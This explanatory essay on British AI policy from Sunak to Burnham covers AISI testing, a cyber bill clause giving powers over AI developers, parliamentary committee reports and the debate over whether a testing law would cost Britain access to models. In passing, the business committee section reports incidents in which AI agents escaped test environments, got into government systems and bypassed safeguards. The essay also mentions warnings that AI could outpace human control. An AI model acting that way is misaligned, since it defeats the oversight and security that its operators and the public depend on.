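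AI developers have not settled on what to measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought loss was a better guide than computing power alone, because more efficient training seemed to account for much of the recent acceleration (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that it ignores the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. If the scientists who build these systems still disagree about what to measure, Sunak had good reason in 2023 to avoid setting a technical limit in law.

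The American rule ended because President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, not because the rule had become obsolete. A later order required officials to review everything done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Presidents can revoke their predecessors' executive orders as quickly as they can issue new ones. In 2026 Trump signed another order, which expands voluntary government oversight of frontier models but does not require licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

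### When would anyone know enough?

Neither Sunak nor his ministers said how much understanding would be enough. Three years after the speech, AISI's directors gave the prime minister their view of what they knew.

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister who had taken office in July (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They told him that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them. The Straits Times published these passages in a Reuters report, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

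Sunak had expected his institute to reduce the government's ignorance, and in one sense it did, because AISI can now measure how quickly models are improving. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Suppose that a bill takes two years from first draft to enforcement. In that time, the tasks would become eight times as long at the slower rate, and about 28 times as long at one doubling every five months. Faster progress makes a detailed technical rule more likely to be out of date by the time it is enforced, but it also makes waiting two years riskier.

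The assumption that understanding would catch up with the technology looks doubtful. Testers know far more about what frontier models can do than they did in 2023, but the models have changed too, and knowing how to measure an ability is different from knowing how to control it. If ministers wait until someone can show that safety methods will work on the next generation of models, those models may already be in use by then.

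Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would commit not to cross a given limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models' behaviour. Ignorance, which was Sunak's reason to delay the law, would then be a reason to delay the next model. A government could put the same commitment into law, but it would have to choose the limits and decide what counts as good enough, and AISI's letter gives little reason to think anyone can yet do this well. Ministers would need to know much less to require that companies let AISI test their models and tell it when something goes wrong.

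## Why did the governments after Sunak pass no general AI law?

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Keir Starmer's government had a majority of more than 150 seats, enough to pass almost any bill it wanted. But in the King's Speech of 17 July it promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and none of the forty or so bills it listed was an AI bill. It did list a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from hackers, which ministers used two years later to seek their first powers over AI developers.

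Peter Kyle, who had complained in opposition that Sunak had no concrete proposals, became technology secretary. In November 2024 he said he would legislate the following year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with Donald Trump's new administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted to expand the bill, which had been short and covered a few companies, to deal with copyright as well. This brought in a dispute with the publishing and music industries over whether developers may train models on books and music without permission.

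By June 2026 there was still no bill. In a Lords debate that month, one peer said ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety", according to Parallel Parliament. The peer thought the government feared impeding growth and saw Europe as a warning, which is close to Sunak's presumption in favour of innovation. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that Starmer's government had also planned to compel pre-release testing, but that the plan lapsed in his last months in office.

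### Burnham's first autumn

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished the technology department. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. Kanishka Narayan, already a minister under Starmer, became minister for AI at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. That week, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) pointed out in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that a few American and Chinese companies dominated advanced AI, and that nobody knew on what terms Britain would have access to their models. They suggested that Britain develop specialised industries, such as AI for scientific research, partly to have something to offer in return for that access.

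Ministers gave mixed signals over the next two months. On 4 September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks, as Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. A week later the government rejected an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous models. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still get it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

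By the middle of the month, a government spokesperson had said, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient." Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported the statement and noted that ministers had announced no AI bill. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that he was still considering "the full range of potential interventions".

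At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan sounded much less interested in legislating. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. He argued that the country lacked the power supplies and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who said Narayan was "overstating the position". Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their material without a licence, but the law doesn't forbid the training itself. Even if Narayan was right, his argument covered only models trained in Britain, and the models that worried people came from abroad.

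### The clause in the cyber bill

Within weeks, Narayan was considering legislation after all. In a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he said the government might use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI cyber-attacks and loss of control. He gave the example of reporting near misses, in which an AI system almost caused serious harm. A week later the government tabled a new clause.

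The bill covers services such as health, energy and water. It extends the rules to data centres and outside IT providers, requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and raises the fines. The new clause would give the government powers over the companies whose AI these services use. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article in the online magazine UnHerd, explains that if an energy company or data centre relies on an AI model, both the model and its developer could count as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to test them, and penalise it for refusing, wherever it was based.

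The government described the amendment more modestly, as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would consult industry and fill in the details through secondary legislation, which they make under an Act and which Parliament examines much more briefly than an Act. The two accounts are compatible, since a broad power can serve a narrow purpose, but companies won't know what the clause requires of them until they see those rules.

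Smith complained that the government had introduced the clause so late that Parliament would get only one real chance to examine it. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November. The bill had not become law by the end of the month, when Burnham promised to pass it and said the government would table another amendment, on whether the new rules should cover its own services.

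If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will have given up Sunak's reliance on voluntary testing, an important part of his approach. The clause still falls well short of a general AI law, because ministers would have to show a connection with an essential service and would not routinely test every frontier model. That requirement may not limit them much, since every leading model is probably used by at least one hospital, power company or data centre.

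### What two committees wanted

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Seven of the committee's eleven members belonged to the governing party.

Four of the gaps concern what the government can find out. It has no statutory power to access models, no independent party has to verify companies' safety claims, developers don't have to report incidents, and whistleblowers have too little protection. A fifth gap is that developers don't have to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it.

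Three more concern control. The government cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment. It has too little control over what companies do with models during training and internally before release, which matters more now that developers use their models to build the next ones. There are also too few safeguards for irreversible releases. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back once people have downloaded them.

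The remaining two are that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and that people harmed by AI lack adequate means of redress.

The committee made recommendations on each gap but thought no single approach would be enough. It suggested combining targeted rules for known risks with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also wanted the government to explain how old and new laws would fit together.

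The MPs on the committee based much of their case for regulation on economic growth. They cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, but argued that people and businesses would not adopt technology they didn't trust. That trust had been damaged by recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. Sunak had presumed that regulation was more likely to stifle innovation than to help it, and the committee argued the reverse. However, the £38 billion is an estimate of what AI might be worth, not of how much would be lost without regulation.

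The committee also worried about disagreements between AISI and a developer. If AISI's tests suggest that a model is dangerous and the developer's own tests suggest it is safe, the developer decides what to do. MPs thought elected ministers should make such decisions and answer to Parliament for them.

Two months earlier, on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had criticised the other half of the non-statutory approach, the reliance on existing regulators. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee's report, calls the law "patchy and confused". Many regulators dealt with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinated their work. The committee had heard about software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without good cause, and about profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people.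 It called for a wide-ranging AI bill and one independent statutory body to oversee the field.

The human rights committee also thought developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that used their systems. Sunak's ministers had described the same problem in 2024, in their example of the accountancy firm with the biased hiring tool, but neither they nor Labour ministers had fixed it.

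Most of the human rights committee's cases have little to do with frontier AI. A prison service, for example, cannot move to another country if Parliament regulates how it uses software.

### An agreement before a law

Burnham agreed with the business committee about many of the dangers but wanted to deal with them through international agreement. On 23 September he announced that he would promote global AI rules during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. He said that governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026).

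He gave more detail to the Liaison Committee on 30 November, the day after AISI's directors wrote to warn him about the limits of current safety techniques. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
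- Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third closely match gaps that Byrne's committee had found. Byrne wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that the committee's report had set out many of the principles the prime minister "picked up today". Byrne and the prime minister disagreed mainly about whether Britain should make such rules binding at home before other countries did.

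Meanwhile, the government was putting more money into the kind of work Sunak had begun. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

An international agreement would suit Britain because a company could not avoid the rules by leaving one country. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs the United States and China to join, and either could refuse or insist on terms so loose that they changed nothing. The business committee didn't treat the agreement as an alternative to a British law. On the day it published its recommendations for domestic measures, it also asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention.

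### What if the companies leave?

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that pre-release testing should not become a legal duty. He worried that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" as a result of taking a legal step (Constantin, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, 2026). He thought that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He was right about that, but the business committee had not claimed that a law would make the risks go away.

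Reynolds worried about losing the models that British businesses and public services use. Officials also feared that AISI would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. These risks are separate, because a company could sell its product in Britain while refusing to let AISI see it beforehand, which is roughly what Anthropic did in September.

A safety law could make Britain less safe if it left British defenders without the best AI models while attackers had them. AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Cavanaugh and Singer. In two pilot schemes, government departments used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in their own software.

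Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee accepted that most leading developers were outside British jurisdiction, but countries routinely regulate foreign companies by controlling what they may sell. A German carmaker, for example, has to meet British safety standards to sell cars in Britain. Whether this works for AI depends on how much the developers want British customers.

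Byrne's answer also has a gap. If Britain made testing a condition of sale, an American company could release a model at home, let criminals worldwide use it, and submit it to AISI only when it was ready to sell in Britain. The law would protect British customers from a faulty product but would not ensure that AISI saw every dangerous model before the public did. It would also do little about a Chinese open-weight model that anyone could download. Reynolds's argument doesn't work for those models either, because their developers can't withdraw them from Britain.

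The evidence on whether companies would leave is limited. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Even if the EU's stricter laws explain the whole difference between Britain and the EU, they affected only about four in every hundred releases. But the EU is a much larger market, so companies have more reason to accept its rules than Britain's. Losing one model like Mythos could also matter more than losing twenty minor ones. OpenAI has backed binding British requirements for the few organisations that develop the most capable models, so it is unlikely to leave because of them, although it may have in mind rules that it already meets.

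The American government may matter more than any company. The Trump administration asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, then changed its mind in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed that he had been talking to the companies and the American government to keep AISI's access. The request may explain why Anthropic turned AISI down in September. It shows that Reynolds was right about how dependent Britain is, and a British law might well provoke another. But Britain had no frontier AI law when this request came, so avoiding legislation had not protected its access.

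### Ignorance and dependence

Sunak argued that AI was not yet understood well enough to regulate, while Reynolds worried about Britain's dependence on foreign companies and governments. A minister who shared Reynolds's worry could accept that a testing law was well written, and even that it would make AI safer, but still refuse to pass it for fear that Britain would lose access to the models.

Better science, or a law that required little technical knowledge, would help answer Sunak but might not persuade Reynolds. For that, critics would have to show that developers kept supplying countries that regulated them, or that Britain had enough customers, expertise or allies that developers would lose a lot by leaving.

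Sunak's reason should have weakened as AISI learned more, but Reynolds's may become stronger, because Britain loses more by going without the models as they become more capable. AISI recently found that two OpenAI systems could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. Sunak could have taken such a result as progress towards understanding what to regulate, while for Reynolds it is also a reason to avoid upsetting OpenAI.

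The government's own cyber bill may provide some of the missing evidence. If Parliament passes the bill's new clause and ministers use it on an American developer, they will find out whether the company leaves. Six weeks before Reynolds spoke, Smith had argued that the clause could slow Britain's access to foreign models, much the same objection he made to compulsory testing.
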